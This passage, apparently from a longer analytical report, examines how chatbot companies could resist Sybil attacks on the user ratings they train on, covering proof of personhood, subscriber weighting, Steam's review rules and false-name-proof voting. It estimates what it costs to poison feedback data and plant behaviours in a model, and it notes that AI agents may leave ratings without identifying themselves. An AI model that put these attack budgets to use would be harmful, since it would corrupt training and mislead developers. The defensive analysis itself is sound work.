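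In October 2026, X introduced a different kind of test, a liveness check. The company says it may ask for the check if it flags an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). The user must then record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera instead.

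X calls this a liveness check. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as determining whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically present, rather than coming from a photograph, for example. It doesn't establish whether the same person has already passed the check for another account.

Face ID and Touch ID are especially weak evidence of uniqueness. The phone compares the face or finger with one its owner has stored and reports to the app only whether they match. The owner of one phone could pass the check for any number of accounts unless X also limited accounts per device. X could compare selfie videos between accounts, but Hutchinson describes no such comparison, and a waving hand would provide little to compare.

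The check still slows attackers down, especially those running many accounts. If each check takes 30 seconds, clearing 40 flagged accounts takes 20 minutes, while clearing 200,000 bots takes about 1,700 hours. A copy of World's developer notes from Worldcoin describes the selfie check as a "lower-assurance" sign that a human is in front of the camera and recommends the Orb credential for proving uniqueness.

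### Credentials from governments and other issuers

A government has already done much of the work of giving each person one identity. Anon Aadhaar, a project that uses India's national ID, computes a separate nullifier for each app from the app's own number and the photograph in the person's ID record, as PSE's *Anon Aadhaar Nullifier Overview* explains:

$$\text{nullifier} = H(\text{app's number},\ \text{photo})$$

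The nullifier changes if the data used to compute it changes. A person with a new official photograph, for example, would get a new nullifier, and the app would treat them as somebody new. Passport systems have a similar problem with people who hold two nationalities.

Privacy is harder to protect here than with a secret key on a phone, because the government also has the photograph and could compute every citizen's nullifier and look for matches on a service's list. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers adding a server that signs the passport data with its own secret key before hashing it. The government can't reproduce that signature, but users then have to trust the server with their passport data.

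Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government or private organisation, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder uses it under a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can trace what the holder does, even if they cooperate. World ID is one attempt at this design, though the proposal doesn't require biometrics.

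Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers, so that no single organisation could decide who counts as a person. But one person could then collect a credential from each issuer. If a chatbot company accepts five issuers and allows five ratings per credential, that person could submit 25 ratings. This is still far better than no limit, and the company knows the maximum in advance, unlike with phone numbers.

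Other systems avoid official documents and scanners. BrightID relies on people vouching for those they know, but the Sybils on Renren showed that some people will accept a stranger. In-person events offer firmer evidence. If everyone who wants a credential has to attend a local gathering at the same hour, nobody can collect two. This arrangement meets Douceur's condition that all checks happen simultaneously, but people who are ill, at work or far from an event would go without a credential.

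### Timed human challenges

These systems check each person only once or occasionally. In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) argue that keeping accounts after the check then takes an attacker too little effort. They propose that every account repeatedly prove that a human is attending to it. In each period, such as a day, the account must solve a short puzzle within seconds. The system creates a fresh puzzle for each account and rejects late answers, so an attacker can't solve puzzles in advance or reuse answers.

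If an attacker has m human helpers and each can solve at most τ puzzles per period, the number of accounts s that can stay active is limited to

$$s \le m\,\tau$$

An attacker who runs twice as many accounts needs twice as much human effort to solve the puzzles in every period. This removes the saving described in *Identity Amortization*, a separate paper on attackers who verify several accounts with one SIM card. The effort grows this way only if AI cannot solve the puzzles in time.

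To test that, the researchers asked 30 people to attempt 20 puzzles of each of four types, with time limits between 5 and 30 seconds. They also gave the puzzles to several publicly available AI models.

| Puzzle | People's success | People's average time | AI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted image | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% |
| Solve a short reasoning task | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% |
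| Speak or move as instructed | 100% | 8.1 seconds | About 0% |
| Track or select moving targets | 95% | 14.5 seconds | About 0% |

The AI models averaged 18 seconds on the first type and 22 on the second, so they failed partly because they were slow. A faster model could pass more often without being more accurate. The researchers used the models' standard interfaces and didn't test software built to solve the puzzles or a mixture of AI and human helpers. They call the results illustrative and expect operators to replace puzzle types as AI improves. Operators may have to do this often, given how quickly models have learned to solve CAPTCHAs.

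Retries also help the attacker. Software that solves 18% of reasoning puzzles has about a 63% chance of solving at least one puzzle in five attempts. Allowing only one attempt would prevent this, but would lock out 15% of the honest participants.

Even if AI never solved a puzzle, running many accounts could still take little labor or money, although both rise in proportion to the number of accounts. At 8.1 seconds per puzzle and one puzzle per account per day, one person could keep 40 accounts active with less than six minutes' work a day, while 4,000 accounts would take nine hours a day. At $2 per 1,000 puzzles, the common price of human CAPTCHA solving in 2010, 4,000 accounts would cost $8 a day, or $480 over the 60 days in the earlier attack budget, about as much as their phone codes.

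The company could make the attack far more expensive by sending every account its puzzle at the same moment. With a 30-second limit, one helper could solve three puzzles, so 4,000 accounts would need more than 1,300 helpers. But most honest users would be asleep or busy. Attaching a puzzle to each rating would reach people who are already using the chatbot, though many would stop leaving ratings if each one required an eight-second test instead of a single click.

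### Who is using the credential

A credential from an Orb proves that a unique person enrolled, but not that the same person is giving the rating. World tries to check this with Face Auth, which compares the user's face with the images taken at enrolment. *Lift Off*, a copy of World's description of the process, presents Face Auth as a way to ensure that only the person who enrolled can use a World ID.

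Face Auth should make a stolen phone less useful. It does little to stop owners from selling their ratings, because they can pass the face check themselves and no biometric test can detect that a rating reflects somebody else's opinion.

People have traded these accounts. In 2024, Singapore's police investigated several people suspected of offering to buy or sell Worldcoin accounts. *The Orb's Eye*, an analysis from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, also lists the "covert acquisition of World IDs" by hostile states and other groups as a risk, but does not estimate how many credentials have changed hands. Sellers would probably be easy to find, since people have created YouTube accounts for a black-market client at 11 cents each.

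Renting verified people would probably cost more than buying phone codes. If each person charged $1.50, the standard payment for a survey in Westwood's study, the smaller attack, with 40 people, would cost $60, and the larger one, with 4,000 people, would cost $6,000. That is roughly 6 to 15 times the price of the phone codes. The larger attack would also be hard to keep secret, since any of the thousands of people recruited could report it, while recruiting only 40 would be much less risky.

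The price could fall if one person rented out the same credential many times. A World ID produces a different nullifier for each service, so its owner could sell ratings to attackers on hundreds of sites, and the nullifiers would not show that the ratings came from the same person. SIM farms keep their prices low in the same way. But on any one chatbot, two attackers who hired the same person would have to share that person's cap.

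Buying a World ID may be riskier than renting one. Version 4.0 lets people recover their accounts, so a seller might be able to take the World ID back and sell it again. It could then stop working for the first buyer before the attack was finished.

People can hand their accounts to AI agents without going through a criminal market. Somebody who lets an agent answer email and book travel may also let it use a chatbot, and the agent may leave ratings. AgentKit makes this delegation visible to sites that support it, so a chatbot company could give those ratings no weight. But an agent that used its owner's logged-in browser wouldn't identify itself, and the earlier survey tests suggest that a company would sometimes fail to notice it.

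### Privacy, exclusion and the regulators

An iris is a poor password because its owner can't change it after a leak. Critics have also complained that World was "essentially bribing people" with cryptocurrency to hand over biometric data, as The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reported. Paying people to enrol is a particular problem for proof of personhood, because somebody who enrols only for the money has little reason to protect the credential and may be willing to sell it.

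Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) argues that World praises decentralisation while building an app that keeps its users' money, messages and identity in one place. *The Orb's Eye* warns that an authoritarian government that controlled the Orbs could use them to track people across borders.

World replies that it never sees the images. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company as saying that the Orb encrypts them, sends them to the user's phone and then permanently deletes its own copy. Several parties then compare the encrypted iris codes without access to the underlying data. This is a much better design than a central database of photographs, but users have to trust that every Orb runs the software World describes.

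Regulators have not always accepted these assurances. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's agency barred the company from paying people for their scans.

In December 2024, a Bavarian regulator ordered World to let users have their iris data erased. World said it would appeal and argued that its split codes were anonymous. Erasure raises a problem for any system of this kind. If the system deletes all its data about a person, it can't recognise them when they return, and they can enrol again under a new key. A chatbot company would then see a new nullifier with an unused cap. Preventing this means keeping enough data to recognise the person, so the erasure is incomplete.

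Every method also excludes some honest people. Forrester notes that eye disorders can make iris recognition less accurate, and that alcohol may cause false rejections by widening the pupil. In May 2025 the United States had Orbs in only six places. Government credentials leave out people without accepted papers, and timed puzzles can be impossible for people with impaired sight, hearing or movement. A chatbot company could reach more of its users by accepting several kinds of proof, but some people could then have more than one.

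### What AI developers use today

No AI developer has publicly said that it uses proofs of personhood to cap or weight the feedback it trains on. The closest step is a privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 and allows Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, to ask some users for government ID and a selfie (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*).

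Anthropic uses these checks to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. On its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, the company promises, "We are not using your identity data to train our models." It also says it uses the data only to confirm a person's identity. Using the data to determine which accounts should share a feedback cap would seem to go beyond that purpose, even if no passport or photograph entered the training set.

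A company that trains on a random 1% of ratings could choose the sample first and then ask only the users who gave those ratings for proof of personhood. An attacker couldn't tell in advance which accounts the company would choose, so they would need an enrolled person ready for every account. However, honest users who refused would drop out of the sample, so the company would have to check whether they rated answers differently from those who agreed.

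## Counting paying customers more: Steam reviews and chatbot subscriptions

Some users will refuse to prove who they are, but subscribers have already given the company a payment card. The company could give their ratings more weight, assuming that few attackers will pay for thousands of subscriptions. Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, has used a stricter version of this idea since 2016. It gives no weight to some reviews by people who didn't buy the game there.

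### Steam's purchase rule

Steam reviews either recommend a game or don't, and the game's review score is the percentage that do. Developers can get free keys, codes that add a game to a Steam account, and give them away or sell them through other shops. In September 2016, Valve (2016) reported that some developers were using keys on alternate accounts to praise their own games, and that some organisations sold positive reviews. For at least 160 games, reviewers who had used a key were substantially more positive than those who had bought the game on Steam.

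Such a gap can have an honest cause, since people who helped to fund a game often like it more. In other cases, Valve found large batches of duplicated or generated reviews, or accounts linked to the developer. It banned those reviews, but was finding it harder to tell which of the remaining key reviews were honest, so it stopped counting any key reviews towards the score.

Many of the people whose reviews stopped counting had paid for the game outside Steam. Kotaku Australia collected complaints from developers, one of whom reported more than 16,000 users from crowdfunding and direct sales. Another said half the reviews of one game no longer counted. About 200 titles with one or two reviews lost their score until a Steam customer reviewed them. About 14% of games moved to a different score category, some up and some down, mostly because they had been close to a boundary.

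A week later, Valve made reviews by key users visible by default again because customers had complained that helpful ones were hard to find, but it still left all key users' reviews out of the score. In March 2017 it also stopped counting reviews by people who had received a game as a gift or played it during a free weekend, as Motherboard reported. Games that are free for everyone were exempt.

According to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, a review now counts only if the account bought the game on Steam and has played it, though anyone who has played it can still write one. Valve also excludes reviews from periods when many people mark a game down for reasons unrelated to it. The purchase rule can't filter out these reviews because angry customers have also bought the game.

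### What a bought review costs

The effect of the purchase rule depends on how many reviews a developer needs. If P of a game's N reviews are positive, the number of extra positive reviews needed to reach 70% is

$$k = \frac{0.7N - P}{0.3}$$

rounded up. A game with 69 positive reviews out of 100 needs four more, and one with 6,900 out of 10,000 needs 334. With free keys, both cost almost nothing.

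Now suppose the game costs $20 and Steam keeps 30% of each sale. A developer who buys its own game gets the other $14 back, so each fake review costs $6. Reaching 70% would cost the small game's developer $24 and the large game's developer about $2,000. A developer could also temporarily cut the price to $2, which would lower the cost of each review to 60 cents. A rival who buys the game to leave negative reviews gets none of the money back.

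A chatbot subscription is a better barrier in this respect, because the attacker pays the company under attack. Ratings built on payment paths between AI agents rely on the same principle. But one subscription lets a user rate thousands of answers on any subject, while a Steam purchase only lets them review the game they bought.

### Which plans can train a chatbot

No major AI developer has disclosed giving subscribers' feedback extra weight. But developers' data policies still affect whose preferences count, because they exclude some customers by default. The table shows these policies as of 2026.

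| Product | Conversations that may train models | Left out by default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, Plus and Pro, unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and the API |
| Claude | Free, Pro and Max, if the user allows it | Claude for Work, Claude Gov and the API |
| Gemini app | Personal accounts with the Keep Activity setting on | Temporary chats |
| Gemini API | Unpaid use | Paid use |
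| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise |

Paying for the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use the model directly, removes a customer's influence on training. According to Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, even free use of AI Studio counts as paid if the account has access to a project with active billing. In the consumer products, free users and individual subscribers have the same default for training use, while organisations that pay for many employees are usually left out of the training data.

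Ratings often follow different data rules from conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that when a user rates an answer, the company may train on the whole conversation even if that user has opted out of training. Similarly, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to use the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with any feedback they send while Keep Activity is off. Limiting the number of ratings from an account would therefore not necessarily limit how much text it contributes.

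Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has separate versions for consumer and commercial plans. Under both, the company may train on conversations that users rate, but owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off ratings for their whole organisation. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced in March 2026 that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its coding assistant, Copilot, come under the same opt-out as everything else.

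These opt-outs weaken security because an attacker will never use them. Suppose fake accounts produce 5% of the conversations from which a company infers feedback. If half of the honest users opt out, the fake accounts' share rises to 9.5%. The exceptions for ratings keep more honest users in the data, although many of those users may not realise that a single click on a rating overrides their opt-out.

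A company that wants to weight ratings by account also has to do so before it removes user IDs from them. Anthropic removes the user ID from a rating before using it. It could still attach a weight and apply a per-user cap before removing the ID, but afterwards it would have difficulty finding all the ratings from an account that turned out to be fake. Google lists subscription information among the data it collects to run and improve its services, so it has what it would need to weight ratings by plan, though it doesn't say that it does.

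OpenAI may train on vetted users' sessions in Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme, even when they have switched training off. Daybreak is part of its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. OpenAI says this training is meant to strengthen safeguards against misuse. It gives those users a larger presence in the data, though OpenAI doesn't describe giving their ratings more weight.

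### What a weight of 20 does

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each give one rating, and 5% of them pay. If each subscriber's rating counts 20 times as much as a free user's, the 50,000 subscribers have a combined weight of 1 million and the 950,000 free users have 950,000. Subscribers have 51% of the total weight.

The weighting also makes the result noisier, because it depends more on fewer people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same random error:

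$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_u w_u\right)^2}{\sum_u w_u^2}$$

Here the effective sample is 1.95 million squared, divided by 20.95 million, or about 181,500. The company has collected a million ratings but gets the precision of fewer than a fifth of them. That is still plenty for common subjects. In a language with only 1,000 raters and the same share of subscribers, the effective sample is about 180.

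These figures apply if everyone rates equally often. If subscribers gave five ratings each and free users gave one, subscribers would have 84% of the influence. A company can avoid this by averaging each account's ratings before applying the weight.

### Buying the most weight per dollar

An attacker will buy whichever kind of account gives the most weight per dollar. A $20 subscription with a weight of 20 gives one unit of weight per dollar. A free account with a weight of 1 costs about 10 cents to open, the price of a cheap phone verification code, so it gives ten units per dollar. The attacker will therefore open free accounts instead of buying subscriptions.

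Let w_p and c_p be the weight and cost of a paid account, and w_f and c_f those of a free one. Free accounts are the better buy as long as

$$\frac{w_f}{c_f} > \frac{w_p}{c_p}$$

At these prices, the two are equally good when a free account's weight falls to 0.1. A subscriber then counts 200 times as much as a free user, which matches the price ratio.

The next table shows what this does to an attacker who wants 10% of the total weight, again with one rating per account.

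| Subscriber's weight relative to a free user's | Subscribers' share of honest influence | Effective sample size | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000,000 | $11,100 |
| 20 | 51% | 181,500 | $21,700 |
| 200 | 91% | 59,900 | $121,700 |
| Free users not counted | 100% | 50,000 | $111,100 |

A weight of 20 roughly doubles the cost of the attack. The attacker still uses free accounts, but needs more of them to reach 10% because the honest users' total weight is higher. The cost peaks at a weight of 200. Beyond that, subscriptions are cheaper for the attacker than free accounts, and reducing free users' influence further only removes honest weight that the attacker would have had to match. By then the company is almost ignoring its free users, who make up 95% of the total.

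Extra weight can even help an attacker with a narrow goal. In the earlier attack budget, planting a behaviour took 200 items, five from each of 40 free accounts. Two subscribers with a weight of 20 could supply the same total weight with ten ratings. They would cost $40 instead of $4, but two accounts are much harder to detect than 40. Ten heavily weighted ratings may have less effect than 200 separate ones, since the number of training steps on poisoned data also seems to matter, but the attacker could make up for this with a few more subscriptions.

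The prices can also change. If feedback from free-trial users counted as much as feedback from subscribers, an attacker would need to spend only what it costs to open a trial. Steam closed a similar gap when it stopped counting reviews from free-weekend players, although Valve's stated aim was to make the score more relevant. Someone who already subscribes for other reasons also pays nothing extra to attack.

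The same rule applies to verified users. If renting a verified person costs $1.50, as in the earlier estimate, an attacker gets more influence per dollar from verified accounts once each counts more than 15 times as much as a free account.

Raising the cost of free accounts can achieve more than favouring subscribers. Suppose a company gives new free accounts a weight of 0.1 and gives full weight to subscribers and to free accounts with 60 days of activity. An attacker's cheapest source of weight is then to open a free account for 10 cents and have an AI agent visit it weekly for another 36 cents until it earns full weight, which yields about two units per dollar. If nearly all honest users have full weight, gaining 10% of the total weight costs about $51,000. This is more than twice the cost under a subscriber weight of 20, and established free users count as much as subscribers. The attack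 would cost even more if the company closed some of the fake accounts in the meantime.

### Votes that cost money

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people choose between two options and can buy extra votes under false names. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting more than one vote. When extra votes are free, the best such rule is nearly useless. It picks an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise decides by coin toss, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

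Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, showed how a small cost changes this. In their model, a voter's first vote is free and each further vote costs c, where winning is worth 1. The rule is safe if one more vote never raises a voter's chance of winning by more than c, because the vote then costs at least as much as it is worth. When both options have some support and option A leads by x_A − x_B votes, the best safe rule chooses A with probability

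$$\min\left\{1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

If c is 0.15 and A leads by four votes to two, A has an 80% chance of winning. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). Such close votes are rare in a large electorate, so the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1.

A company choosing between two versions of a model in an A/B test could use this formula to decide how large a lead to trust. Since the formula sets the value of winning at 1, c is the price of an account divided by what the result is worth to the attacker. If the result is worth $10,000 and an account costs 10 cents, c is 0.00001, and the company should trust only a lead of at least 50,000 votes. With a million voters, that is a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. If every extra vote required a $20 subscription, a lead of 250 votes would be enough.

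The condition also explains the ratio of 200 in the previous table. If an account's influence must never be worth more than the account costs, a $20 subscription can safely carry 200 times the influence of a 10-cent free account. The company doesn't have to know what each attacker pays, because Wagman and Conitzer's results need only a minimum cost that applies to everyone. For a chatbot company, that minimum is the price the most efficient SIM farm pays, not the market average. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs for extra identities.

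The protection fails when supporters share the expense. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c is 0.15. If A's two supporters each buy one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also withstands such groups, but it often goes against the majority. It does so at least 40% of the time in very large electorates when c is 0.1 and each option is favoured by between a third and two-thirds of voters. A political movement whose members each bought a subscription would be such a group.

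*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) identifies another weakness. An attacker who can credibly commit their Sybils to a strategy in advance can break mechanisms that would otherwise be false-name-proof. Training a reward model is also more complicated than a vote between two options, so these results are only a guide to setting weights.

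### Whether subscribers speak for everyone

Even without an attacker, extra weight for subscribers changes what the model learns if their preferences differ from other people's. Suppose 5% of users subscribe, and 60% of subscribers prefer detailed answers, compared with 40% of free users. With equal weights, 41% of the feedback favours detailed answers, so training pushes the model towards short ones. If each subscriber counts 20 times, the share rises to 50.3%, and training pushes the model slightly towards detailed ones.

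OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub don't report in their data policies what share of ratings comes from subscribers or how subscribers' preferences differ from those of free users, so outsiders can't use these policies to calculate how much giving subscribers more weight would shift the overall ratings. Subscribers probably use chatbots more for work, and a $20 monthly fee is a much larger part of a typical income in India than in the United States. Extra weight for subscribers would therefore probably favour professional users in rich countries.

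When Valve removed key users from Steam's review scores, 86% of games stayed in the same category. This suggests that key users and Steam purchasers often agreed, or that key users were too few to matter. It is an imperfect comparison of paying and non-paying users, because many key users had paid for their games and some of the rest were fake.

Before GitHub began training on customers' data by default, it used data from Microsoft employees, a small and thoroughly verified group, and found that users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. An attacker would find it hard to pose as thousands of employees, so this feedback is well protected from Sybils. But GitHub still wanted data from outside the company to cover a wider range of uses.

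Excluding business customers works against that aim. An employee may want code that follows their employer's standards, while a student may want an explanation of each line. If the chatbot company trains mostly on individual accounts, it will learn more about what the student wants. Giving individual subscribers extra weight wouldn't replace the missing feedback from employees.

### Reweighting and the price of a rare identity

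Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to groups that it under-represents. If a group makes up a share P_g of all users and S_g of the ratings, each of its ratings gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and a million of them leave one rating each. Speakers of one language are 10% of users but give only 1% of the ratings, or 10,000. Weighting the ratings to match each group's share of users makes each of theirs count ten times and everyone else's about 0.91 times. Those speakers then have 10% of the influence, but the effective sample size falls from a million to 550,000.

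An attacker can now buy ten units of weight for 10 cents by claiming to speak that language. That is 100 units per dollar, compared with one unit per dollar for the subscription in the earlier example. The table shows what an attacker would achieve under different rules with 10,000 such accounts, which cost about $1,000.

| Rule | Sybils' share of the language's influence | Sybils' share of all influence |
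|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 50% | 1.0% |
| Weights fixed before the attack | 50% | 9.1% |
| Weights recalculated after the attack | 50% | 5.0% |
| Recalculated, with no weight above 3 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Random invitations within each language | 9.1% | 0.9% |

Recalculating the weights limits the attacker to the language's 10% of the influence, however many accounts they open. This protects speakers of other languages, but the Sybils still take half of the influence meant for the group the company was trying to help. A maximum weight of 3 reduces the damage to everyone else, but without an attack it would leave the language with 3.2% of the influence instead of 10%.

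Finer categories make the problem worse. A company might weight by age, country, education and language together, and find only five raters in a category that makes up 0.1% of its users. Each rater would count 200 times. Someone who added five fake accounts to that category, for about 50 cents, would have half of its influence, as much as 500 ordinary accounts. Language models make the fake personas easy to maintain, as the synthetic survey respondents showed. Merging small categories removes the largest weights, but it treats different groups as one.

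Checking group membership helps only if passing the check costs enough. For a group defined by country, the company could require a local phone number. If each account in the group has a weight of ten, a number that costs 10 cents gives an attacker 100 units of weight per dollar, while a Japanese number at $4.93 gives about two. Official documents would be a stronger check, but people without them may belong to the groups that the company hears from least.

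In the last row of the table, the company invites randomly chosen speakers of each language to leave ratings, instead of multiplying the few ratings that arrive on their own. We assume that one in ten honest users accepts and that every fake account does. The Sybils then compete with the 100,000 speakers who would accept an invitation, rather than only the 10,000 who had already left a rating. If only one in 100 honest users accepted, the Sybils would again hold half of the language's influence, so the company would have to make the invitations easy to answer.
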